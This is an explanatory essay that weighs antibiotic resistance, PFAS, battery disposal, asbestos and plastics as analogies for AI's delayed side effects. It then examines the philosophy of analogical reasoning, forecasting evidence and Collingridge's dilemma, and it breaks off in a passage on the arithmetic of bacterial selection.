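# Antibiotic resistance, persistent chemicals and battery disposal as analogies for the side effects of AI

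## The three histories and who compares AI to them

Antibiotics, the synthetic chemicals called PFAS and ordinary batteries each solved a real problem and came into wide use before their harm became visible. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite histories like these, or similar ones such as asbestos and plastics, as warnings. In these histories, the harm appears years or decades after the product spreads. By then it is expensive to repair, because so many people depend on the product or because so much of it is already in the soil, the water or the walls. Harm of this kind is delayed harm. A template is a past case that someone uses to predict how a new technology will go wrong or to choose a remedy for it.

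The three histories share that outline, but their mechanisms have little in common. An antibiotic stops working because the bacteria that survive it multiply. PFAS accumulate because almost nothing breaks them down. Batteries do most of their damage after their owners throw them away. So someone who expects AI's side effects to develop like antibiotic resistance is making a different prediction from someone who expects them to build up like PFAS, and should want a different remedy.

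### Three products and their late costs

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Penicillin, which reached ordinary patients in the 1940s, made many deadly infections curable. Already in 1940, the Oxford biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain reported that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Alexander Fleming, who discovered the drug, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. *Alexander Fleming, antibiotic resistance, and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (Stewart, 2023) compares this episode with present efforts to reduce risks from AI. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones room to multiply, an effect biologists call selection pressure. They do not cause the mutations that make bacteria resistant. Resistant infections now directly kill more than a million people a year and play some part in nearly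 five million deaths, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Imperial College London's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance* forecasts 39 million deaths over 25 years. Some remedies are affordable. Denmark, for example, halved antibiotic use on its farms without wrecking its agriculture. Replacement drugs are harder to come by because companies struggle to make money from them.

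PFAS, short for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals, many of which resist water, grease and heat. None of them existed before the Second World War, according to the lawyer Rob Bilott in The Creative Process' *Rob Bilott*. They are useful because of the bond between carbon and fluorine, which very little in nature can break, but the same bond keeps them in soil, water and blood long after they are needed. They became liabilities "precisely because they work so well", according to PFAS Central's *Chemists must learn from PFAS to avoid similar mistakes*. An estimated 97 percent of people in the United States now carry them in their blood, according to Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024). Manufacturers spent years assuring the public that the chemicals were biologically inert, but researchers have since linked them to several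 cancers and to damage to reproduction, the immune system and the developing brain. Bilott was defending chemical companies in 1998 when a man telephoned him about cows dying on his property, as he recounts in UC Santa Cruz's *Forever fighter*. Bilott later wrote to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about one of the chemicals. Federal officials began taking steps toward a ban more than two decades later, according to Inside Climate News' *The Power of One Voice, and Now, Many*.

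Batteries fit the outline least well. Their reactive and often toxic materials do the owner little harm while the case is intact. If someone crushes, burns or buries a battery, however, a lithium-ion cell can catch fire, and metals can leach into the ground. The delay is the working life of the product, and discovering the hazard did not take decades of medical records. The volume of batteries has made the problem pressing. *Global implications of the EU battery regulation* (2023) lists exponential growth in metals extraction, the climate cost of manufacture, and uncertainty about safety and recycling at the end of a battery's life. A common legal response is extended producer responsibility, which makes the maker of a product pay for or organise its collection and disposal. The European Union's Battery Regulation includes such a rule. *Global implications* treats the regulation as badly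 needed but warns that at worst it could hinder climate targets.

### What an AI model is

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote. *Wasted large language models* (Husom, Nylund and Prillard, 2026) explains that a computer runs a model by taking an input, multiplying and adding numbers in a specific way, and producing an output. In a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the input and output are mostly text.

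Training sets a model's weights. An algorithm works through a huge body of data and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to the patterns in the data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to change how a finished model behaves, for instance to make it better at one job or to make it refuse dangerous requests.

The weights of a language model are a file, typically of a few gigabytes to several hundred. Copying the file costs almost nothing, the copies do not wear out, and anyone who has one can run the model. A hosted model runs only on the computers of its developer or another provider, who can alter or withdraw it at short notice. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anybody to download, and cannot recall those copies. Husom and colleagues observe that nobody can be certain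 that a given model has gone out of use, since a copy may still be running somewhere.

Besides the weights, AI leaves behind text, computer code, worn-out hardware, and perhaps people who have stopped practising a skill. Writers who compare AI to a pollutant may mean any of these, and they do not always say which.

### Asbestos, plastics and forever chemicals

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made an early comparison of this type. At a precision medicine conference in Boston on June 18, 2019, he said he thought of machine learning (training models on data) as a kind of asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders used for decades as insulation and fireproofing, and that causes cancer long after people breathe it in. He said machine learning is everywhere, though "at no point did you explicitly install it", and its hidden effects may come to light when it is "already too hard to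 get it all out". HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* and Mathias's *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (2019) both reported the remark, and Mathias added the reason behind it: these systems are easy to trick into false conclusions.

Zittrain gave an example when the subject came up again in Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020). According to the Berkman Klein Center, Zittrain's own research centre, MIT students changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's image software then identified the cat as guacamole with 100 percent certainty. The worry is that a hospital may acquire a model inside some other product, without anyone there deciding to adopt AI, and that the model may have a weakness that ordinary use does not reveal. In the 2019 remark, as HealthExec and Mathias relayed it, Zittrain warned of the problem but did not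 propose a remedy. The 2020 warning was conditional on health-care AI being "done wrong", which suggests that Zittrain objected to careless adoption, not to medical AI as such.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, also compares AI to asbestos, to make an economic argument. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, a September 2025 post in his newsletter Pluralistic, he describes a salesman persuading an employer to replace its staff with AI, which then does the work badly. Later, the investors who have been covering the AI companies' losses stop paying, and the companies shut the models off. By then the former staff have retired or retrained, so no one does the work at all. Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He wants the investment bubble to burst as soon as possible, before more damage builds up, and thinks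 critics can help burst it by attacking the claim that AI can do people's jobs. He made the same comparison and proposed much the same remedy in the Guardian, in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*. Web developers picked up the comparison too, and Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes the newsletter post with delight.

In January 2026, Doctorow (2026) applied the word "asbestos" to AI-written software in *Code is a liability (not an asset)*. He argues that a program needs upkeep for as long as it runs, because the world around it changes. His best example is location software that, when it could not place a device, reported the middle of the area where the device might be. This was harmless until people began using such software to hunt for stolen phones, and angry strangers turned up at a house in Kansas. AI lets a company produce code far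 faster than its engineers can check it, so the company also takes on upkeep faster, and Doctorow predicts generations of work in "digital asbestos removal". He makes exceptions for one-off scripts that touch no other system and for routine code that an experienced engineer has time to check. He objects to managers who set a pace that rules out checking.

In the 2025 version, people suffer because the AI goes away, and in the 2026 version, because its products stay. Only the second is much like asbestos. The first also depends on the models disappearing, which open-weight models need not do. Doctorow himself advised Cornell University to prepare for cheap hardware and promising open-source models after the bubble bursts, so he expects something useful to remain, which nobody expected of asbestos. His premise that AI can write code but cannot do software engineering is also weaker now that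 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His point about upkeep still holds, because code written quickly still has to be kept running. But if AI can also do the repairs, removal becomes cheaper, whereas asbestos could not help with its own removal.

*AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, an essay in the online law and security journal Just Security, compares AI to plastics. Celluloid appeared in the late 1860s as a substitute for the ivory in billiard balls. Plastics production quadrupled during the Second World War, and scientists noticed debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. Plastic particles have since been found in human blood and brains. For Just Security, AI resembles plastics because both get into everything. Search engines have AI features that users cannot remove, and almost 65 percent of Americans do not recognise when they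 are using AI, so consumers can hardly influence the market through what they buy.

Just Security draws three proposals from this. It calls for American legislation modeled on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, but acknowledges that such a law is only as good as its enforcement. It also calls for public libraries to teach people to spot AI and use it deliberately, and for governments to decide in advance, sector by sector, how much risk they will accept. By contrast, America's national strategy against plastic pollution is non-binding, and most of the action falls to states and cities.

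The best-known advocate of the PFAS comparison is the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. On April 3, 2025, its podcast released *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, an interview with Bilott. The producers present PFAS as a cautionary tale about slow, invisible harms, and say the purpose of the comparison is to act on irreversible harms "before they become permanent". The closest the episode comes to a policy is a rule Bilott brought up, under which the EPA requires tests on new chemicals before approving them. The Center added a note that the agency under President Trump had announced its intent to roll that review back. The producers also recommend episodes on the tobacco and food industries, so they are probably as interested in how companies behave as in chemistry. Miranda Bogen makes the same comparison in her essay *What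 if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, focusing on low-dose harms that build up unseen.

Both the plastics and the PFAS comparisons shift from physical persistence to social dependence. The Center fears that AI will become "irreversibly entangled in our society", and Just Security fears it will be like a thread that no one can pull out of the cloth. But PFAS stay in a river whether or not anybody depends on them, and plastic particles would remain even if society gave up plastic tomorrow. Dependence is a serious problem, but people can undo it if they are willing to accept the disruption, and the chemistry of forever chemicals is no evidence about how great that disruption would be for AI.

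### Other precedents, other remedies

Writers with a similar worry have used other precedents, and the choice of precedent strongly influences the remedy they propose. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024) draws a different recommendation from each of its three. From mustard gas it draws the case for international agreements against dangerous AI. From dynamite it draws nearly the opposite advice, to make AI tools widely available so that defenders have them too. Leaded gasoline is its example of delayed harm. The physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that the fuel was a public health hazard, but General Motors dismissed the warning, and it stayed standard for another fifty years. The lesson there is to listen to critics before a system spreads.

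*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares the emissions of data centres to chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer and that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for transparency by citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented what their data showed. It is the most careful of these sources, explicitly saying that AI need not follow the same course and that AI companies need not share those companies' motives.

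*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Two of the nine side-effect analogies compare AI to a pollutant. "Environmental pollutant" draws policymakers' attention to the supply chain and the energy that training consumes. "Societal pollutant", or its variant "toxin", draws attention to the declining quality and reliability of online information.

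The comparison with chlorofluorocarbons belongs under the first of those headings. The others fit less well. Doctorow and Just Security describe damage to society, but most of it concerns jobs, skills and software rather than the quality of information. Zittrain's asbestos comparison is closer to a neighbouring entry, "source of unanticipated risks". Antibiotics, PFAS, plastics and batteries are not among the 55 entries, and asbestos is mentioned only in passing, as an analogy that influenced early debates about nanotechnology.

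Maas does not want people to give up analogies, and doubts that they could. The survey reports some evidence that the choice of analogy matters. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward law and order, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures, though a majority of them still favored law and order. Maas mainly cautions that an analogy can miss a key trait of the technology, or attribute to it one that it lacks, and that lawmakers may then write the mistake into law.

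### The missing battery argument

No one seems to have compared AI to battery disposal at length, so this is by far the least developed of the three analogies. Sources that mention batteries are discussing actual batteries. *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (2023) links advances in AI to rising demand for lithium-ion cells and says that computer scientists neglect electronic waste. TechNewsWorld's *Forrester's Keys To Taming 'Jekyll and Hyde' Disruptive Tech*, about a study by the research firm Forrester, mentions battery disposal as a problem of internet-connected devices, which Forrester treats separately from AI.

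Husom and colleagues come closest to a disposal argument by applying the EU's waste rules to language models. Those rules rank prevention first, then re-use, recycling, recovery and, last, disposal. The researchers count a model as waste once its users discard it and stop running it, but acknowledge that discarded software takes up no space, releases no harmful substances and leaves no residue once deleted. They want developers to keep existing models in service for longer, mainly to save the energy used to train new ones. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't address toxic leftovers, which are the main concern in the battery comparison.

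In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone consider what the law should do about driverless taxis and delivery robots that their owners abandon. These machines would normally contain large batteries. Stone and Stone compare them to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades.

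## When a historical comparison can predict anything

Asbestos, plastics and PFAS caused harm, but that by itself is not a reason to expect the same from AI. Philosophers of science have long studied what would justify such an inference, and their standards are stricter than most people who make these comparisons seem to assume.

### How an argument from analogy works

Someone who argues from analogy takes two things that are alike in some respects and concludes that a further feature of one is probably shared by the other. The conclusion is never certain. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes divided such comparisons into known similarities (the positive analogy), known differences (the negative analogy), and features of the first thing that nobody has yet checked for in the second (the neutral analogy). A prediction by analogy is a guess that the second thing will turn out to have one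 of these unchecked features.

The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out analogies in a table with one column for each thing being compared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains. Each row shows a similarity or difference between the things. Each column shows how one thing's features are connected, and above all which of them cause which.

Most people judge an analogy by counting similarities. In 1785 Thomas Reid pointed out that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures on them. The similarities were real, but Reid did not know which of them, if any, had made life possible on Earth. An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life may exist on Mars. The cold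 of present-day Mars makes it more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but it also makes life less likely, so early Mars was probably the better place for life.

Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the predicted feature. She also ruled out an analogy if the two things were known to differ in a feature essential to that link. Her first requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve similarities to this attraction, and called for an experiment to test the prediction.

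Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, loosened the rule in 2010. He asks for a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the predicted one. The connection may be a cause, a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. When the prediction is that a technology will do harm, the relevant connection is nearly always causal, so Hesse and Bartha ask for much the same thing.

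The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each one depends on particular facts about its subject. Galileo could infer mountains from points of light on the moon because shadows form the same way there as on Earth. Norton's view and Bartha's both imply that anyone drawing an analogy to AI should examine AI itself.

A good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals, together with the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". That was enough to justify testing whether natural selection explained the facts. Someone who thinks AI might develop like PFAS, and wants researchers to check, makes a similarly modest claim. A prediction that AI will develop like PFAS needs much more support.

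### A PFAS argument that fails

PFAS were useful and widespread, and they did harm. AI is also useful and widespread, but those two similarities aren't enough to predict that it will do harm. An argument based on them would also predict harm from spectacles, which are useful and widespread too. Hesse's table shows why the argument fails.

| Feature of PFAS | Did it cause the harm? | Does AI have it? |
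|---|---|---|
| Useful | No, though it is why people bought them | Yes |
| In wide use | Only by exposing more people | Yes |
| Break down very slowly, so that they build up | Yes | Depends on which part of AI one means |
| Damage the body at the levels people are exposed to | Yes | Needs a counterpart, and evidence of harm |

The argument depends entirely on the top two rows. Wide use multiplies the harm from each exposure, so it matters only if each exposure does some harm.

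To repair the argument, someone would have to name something in AI that lasts after its release, builds up as more is released, and does more damage as it accumulates. Badly checked code and published weights are two candidates, but they behave quite differently, so each needs its own evidence. The Center for Humane Technology's version is better than the short one because it specifies slow and invisible harm. But slowness and invisibility describe how long people took to notice the harm from PFAS. They don't explain what caused it, so they give little reason to expect similar harm from AI.

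### Asbestos and carbon nanotubes

Zittrain and Doctorow have both compared AI to asbestos. Toxicologists also used asbestos to predict the harm carbon nanotubes could do, and their prediction held up. Carbon nanotubes are hollow threads of carbon, far thinner than a hair, with a growing range of medical and commercial uses. Some are about the size and shape of asbestos fibres and last about as long in the body. Toxicologists knew a good deal about how asbestos does its damage, which gave them a better basis for a warning than the fact that both were fashionable industrial materials.

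Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes that line the chest and abdominal cavities. Cells called macrophages normally surround foreign particles and clear them away. According to *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a macrophage cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and this failure leads to inflammation. *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells* explains that long fibres also stay in the cavity because they do not enter the pores through which short ones can leave. If this account is right, long, straight carbon nanotubes should inflame the lining, and short or tangled ones should not.

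In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tried this on mice. They injected 50 micrograms of material into each animal's abdominal cavity, a convenient stand-in for the lining of the chest. The review *Mesothelioma* lists two samples of long nanotubes, one of short nanotubes, one of tangled nanotubes, and carbon black, a sooty powder that is also carbon but has no fibres. They also injected a long and a short sample of amosite, a type of asbestos. About half the fibres in the long sample exceeded 15 micrometres, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the short sample. Because they had long and short versions of both materials, the researchers could tell whether the length or the substance caused any harm.

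The harm depended on fibre length. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring at least as severe as long asbestos did, while short fibres of either material did almost nothing. Tangled nanotubes, which did not expose cells to long, stiff fibres, also did little harm.

Poland's team had measured early inflammation, but *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* notes that they did not find out whether it would persist and turn into cancer. In another experiment, rats injected with nanotubes shorter than one micrometre had no mesothelioma two years later, as Poland's result would suggest. In a 2014 study, *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*, between 40 and 100 percent of the rats in each dosed group developed tumours. The researchers considered the cancer risk proved in rats but warned against using the figures to assess the risk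 to people, because they had injected the fibres and had no data on inhalation. The comparison with asbestos therefore predicted the kind of harm and which nanotubes would cause it, but it could not predict the dose-response, or how much harm people would suffer at a given level of exposure.

Comparing nanotubes to asbestos was easier for toxicologists than comparing AI to asbestos is for anyone, because nanotubes and asbestos fibres meet the same cells in the same body. The toxicologists could also measure fibre length and use it to decide which nanotubes to avoid. Zittrain's 2019 remark offers no comparable property to measure. Doctorow's complaint about AI-written code comes closer, because one can measure how much of a company's code an experienced engineer has checked. Doctorow expects the checked code to cause less trouble, and this prediction has the advantage of being testable.

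### How well people forecast with analogies

Few comparisons between technologies are tested in a laboratory, but there is some experimental evidence on how well analogies help people forecast other people's decisions. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts predict the decisions made in eight conflict situations. Experts who relied on their unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance.

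The alternative was a fixed procedure, which an earlier version of the study, *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004), describes in more detail. Experts listed as many analogies as they could and rated how similar each was to the case at hand. They then matched the outcome of each analogy to one of the possible outcomes of the case. An administrator derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts did not have to weigh the analogies themselves. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration among experts did not improve accuracy.

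Analogies evidently carry some information about conflicts, but the structured forecasts as a whole were wrong more often than right, and they covered only eight situations. The experts in the 60 percent group may also have been better forecasters already. Success with conflicts does not show that the method would work for side effects that take decades to appear. Still, the practice of collecting several cases and deciding what each implies before drawing a conclusion seems worth borrowing. Writers on AI often cite a single case, usually one that ended badly. Few of them have direct experience of the case they cite, although Bilott, the lawyer in the PFAS litigation, does.

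A single analogy can mislead specialists too. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews gives the example of drones, which many military strategists kept judging by the standards of manned aircraft, such as payload and speed. Cheap commercial drones do poorly on both, but Ukraine used them successfully against the Russian invasion in 2022. Andrews recommends proposing several analogies when discussing a new technology, which would at least have drawn the strategists' attention to other features of drones.

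### The warnings that came to nothing

Studying only technologies that did harm makes early warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a hundred new technologies each attract an early warning, and fifteen go on to do serious damage. A book about those fifteen would contain fifteen correct warnings. Its readers might well conclude that early warnings are always right, although 85 percent of the warnings in this invented example were wrong.

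The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a well-known collection of this type. The first, published in 2001, drew twelve lessons from 14 case studies. Among other things, it advised governments to monitor health and the environment over the long term, to compare a technology with its alternatives, and to act on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for endless analysis. The 2013 volume added leaded petrol, mercury, the pesticide DDT and others. Most of the cases are what the agency calls false negatives, in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action.

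The editors chose the cases with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee, and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. People who had already studied the cases extensively wrote the chapters, and outside experts reviewed them. This is a sensible way to find out how companies and governments come to ignore good evidence, but it cannot show how much of the evidence for alarm is good.

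The agency knew about the gap. While preparing the first volume, its editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but received none that they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and gathered 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had since established with high confidence, meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified. The other numbers below come from adding up the verdicts in their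 list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the 32 unsettled cases is Teflon, the non-stick coating that manufacturers made with the help of PFAS. In 2004, critics of health scares listed the alarm over Teflon as an overreaction, but people now cite the industry that made it as a warning.

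Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their numbers weaken the claim that regulators constantly overreact, but they do not show that only four of the 88 feared technologies proved harmless. Their definition counts a scare as a false alarm only if a government acted on it, so it excludes the vaccine scare, however mistaken that was. Harmlessness is also hard to prove, which keeps the count of false alarms low. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. The 88 cases are not a random sample either, since most came from a few writers who were arguing that regulation had gone too far.

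Some of the verdicts can also be disputed. For example, the list classifies the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, but the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

The review also appeared in a book with a position, which matters when weighing its findings. The European Environment Agency supports the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before the proof is complete. Its chapter *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Cambridge Network reports that critics call the principle a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More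 late lessons from early warnings* points out that any decision about a technology prevents some benefits and harms, which might have gone to different people. This makes a case study of a useful product that regulators kept off the market much harder to write than one of DDT, whose damage can be counted.

One of the four false alarms was a prediction from historical precedent. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed 40 to 50 million people. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977. According to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years, which also fitted. And no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate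 the entire population.

The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, after receiving reports of 107 cases and six deaths. There had been many close precedents, but they concerned the timing of epidemics and the ancestry of the virus. The outcome depended mostly on how easily this virus spread and how sick it made people. British researchers had tested this by giving the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

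Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what was at stake and what scientists believed at the time. But one member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested a more cautious option: making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others feared that distributing it would then take too long.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The question about swine flu was settled within one winter, but the effects of most technologies take far longer to appear. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem this creates, now called Collingridge's dilemma. People can change a new technology fairly easily, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to know what to change. Once the effects are plain, so many people, companies and other technologies have adapted to it that changing it is slow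 and expensive.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, are a good example. In Andrews's chronology, industrial chemists developed them between 1928 and 1930, and production grew quickly from the late 1930s. Scientists confirmed in 1931 that the ozone layer existed and in 1934 that it protected life from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody connected the ozone layer with the refrigerants until 1974, about forty years after they had come into wide use. An analogy would probably have made matters worse. Earlier refrigerants such as ammonia were poisonous, so CFCs, which were stable and did not burn, looked much safer by comparison, and they were safer for people in the kitchen.

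A template appeals to people partly because it seems to offer a way out of the dilemma. If AI is similar enough to an older technology, its critics can use what is known about that technology to act while AI is still easy to change. This works only if both technologies cause harm in the same way, which is often the hardest thing to establish early in a technology's life. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) similarly observes that unintended side effects are often hard to predict until a technology is in wide use. Its main example is social networking, and it leaves open whether AI will be an exception.

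The *Late lessons* volumes raise a serious objection to treating the dilemma as a general rule. In the 2013 volume's chapters on health hazards, the agency found "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" and that companies had often resisted such action. On that reading, people frequently knew enough in time and chose not to act. Research and monitoring can remedy ignorance, but research will not help much where a company already has the results and keeps them to itself.

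Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions that people can correct if they turn out badly. Good monitoring reveals mistakes early, and flexible designs make them easier to fix. The proposal to store the swine flu vaccine is an example of this approach. Its drawback is that keeping options open means giving up some of the benefits of committing to a technology or, in an epidemic, losing time. But it doesn't require knowing in advance which historical precedent will prove right.

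### Comparisons that do not predict

Some defenders of historical comparisons think this focus on prediction misses much of their value. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the history of nuclear technology to draw lessons for governing AI, and found the comparison useful in ways that do not depend on close similarity. Hatz accepts the differences that make the comparison easy to criticize. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy, and private companies build most of it. Governments were also far more united about the danger after Hiroshima than they are about AI.

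One use of a historical comparison is to supply concepts. During the Cold War, strategists argued that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because each could destroy the other in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Someone can use the concept to describe the situation and still conclude that the deterrent would fail.

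Nuclear history also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. An equally ambitious proposal for AI sounds less eccentric to someone who knows that governments once seriously debated the Baruch Plan.

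Hatz finds that the nuclear analogy provides cautionary lessons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, seeing it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and researchers take this as a warning against AI agreements that would lock in one country's lead. The analogy can also be instructive where it fails. Several works point out that inspectors can count nuclear material but would struggle to track software, and some recommend monitoring the supply of advanced computer chips instead. Monitoring chips has limits too, because published model weights can spread in a way that has no close nuclear parallel.

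Hatz is persuasive about concepts and imagination, but less so about cautions, because a warning that a policy will fail is also a prediction. The lesson of the Baruch Plan applies only if resentment of American dominance sank the plan and similar resentment would sink an agreement on AI. Hatz acknowledges that history happens only once, so we can't see what would have followed from a different choice. The review covers only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it can show how researchers use the analogy but not whether their recommendations are good.

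The same distinction applies to comparisons with antibiotics, PFAS and batteries. Someone can call AI a forever chemical to start a conversation about lasting effects without identifying a causal mechanism, but a legislator who treats the phrase as a forecast needs one.

### What to ask of each history

Scientists understand fairly well how antibiotics, PFAS and discarded batteries came to cause problems, which makes them better templates than Reid's planets. The main question is whether the same causal mechanisms operate in AI, and only evidence about AI can settle it. More research on bacteria can help researchers decide what to look for, but it will not show whether attacks on AI safeguards evolve in a similar way.

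A comparison's predictive value also depends on how soon after a technology comes into use its harm becomes visible to someone who can act on it. This took one winter for swine flu and decades for CFCs. If an AI failure shows up within days, a comparison with a harm that was slow to appear will exaggerate the danger of waiting. But a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety if the failure stays hidden for years.

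It also matters whether people can reverse the harm, how much that would cost, and who would have to agree. Withdrawing a hosted model, for example, does not undo the decisions its customers have already made with it.

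## How antibiotic use produces resistance, and what was foreseen

Antibiotic resistance develops by natural selection, fast enough for doctors to observe. Bacteria that survive a drug pass their resistance on to their offspring. They can also transfer resistance genes to other bacteria nearby, so resistance can spread faster than by inheritance alone.

### From rare mutants to common ones

A bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides, and sometimes makes a mistake, called a mutation. Most mutations do nothing useful, but in a population of many millions, a few may happen to protect against a drug the bacteria have never been exposed to.

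Bacteria need folate to grow, and they make it with an enzyme that works on a small molecule called PABA. Sulphonamides, for example, a family of drugs in use since 1935, resemble PABA closely enough to block the enzyme. According to *Resistance evolution under potentiated sulphonamide pressure in Escherichia coli*, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can become resistant through a mutation in one of its own genes. More often, it acquires an extra gene for a version of the enzyme that the drug binds poorly.

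Extra genes of this kind often sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes across species. One plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, and then taking any one of them favours resistance to them all. A harmless gut bacterium that survives treatment can later pass its plasmid to one that causes disease.

Antibiotics can select for resistant bacteria even at doses too low to kill susceptible ones. In *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, researchers grew susceptible and resistant bacteria separately in weak solutions of the antibiotic tetracycline. At one-thirtieth of the concentration that stops growth, the susceptible strain grew about 15 percent more slowly than it did without the drug, while the resistant strain seemed unaffected. Over many generations, a difference of that size is enough for the resistant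 strain to take over.

### The arithmetic of selection

Biologists measure this process by following the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria. If one strain has a steady advantage over the other, the ratio changes according to a simple formula:

R/S = (R₀/S₀) · e^(st)

R and S are the numbers of resistant and susceptible bacteria at time t, R₀ and S₀ are the numbers at the start, and e is about 2.718. The selection coefficient, s, is the resistant strain's growth rate minus the susceptible strain's. If t counts generations, s is the resistant strain's advantage per generation. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria rises when s is positive, falls when s is negative, and stays constant when s is zero.

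Suppose that one bacterium in a million is resistant, and that the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria doubles with each generation under the drug. The two groups are equal in number after about 20 generations, because 2^20 is about a million. After 10 generations, only about one bacterium in a thousand is resistant, and a doctor would probably notice nothing. After 30 generations, resistant bacteria outnumber the others by about a thousand to one.

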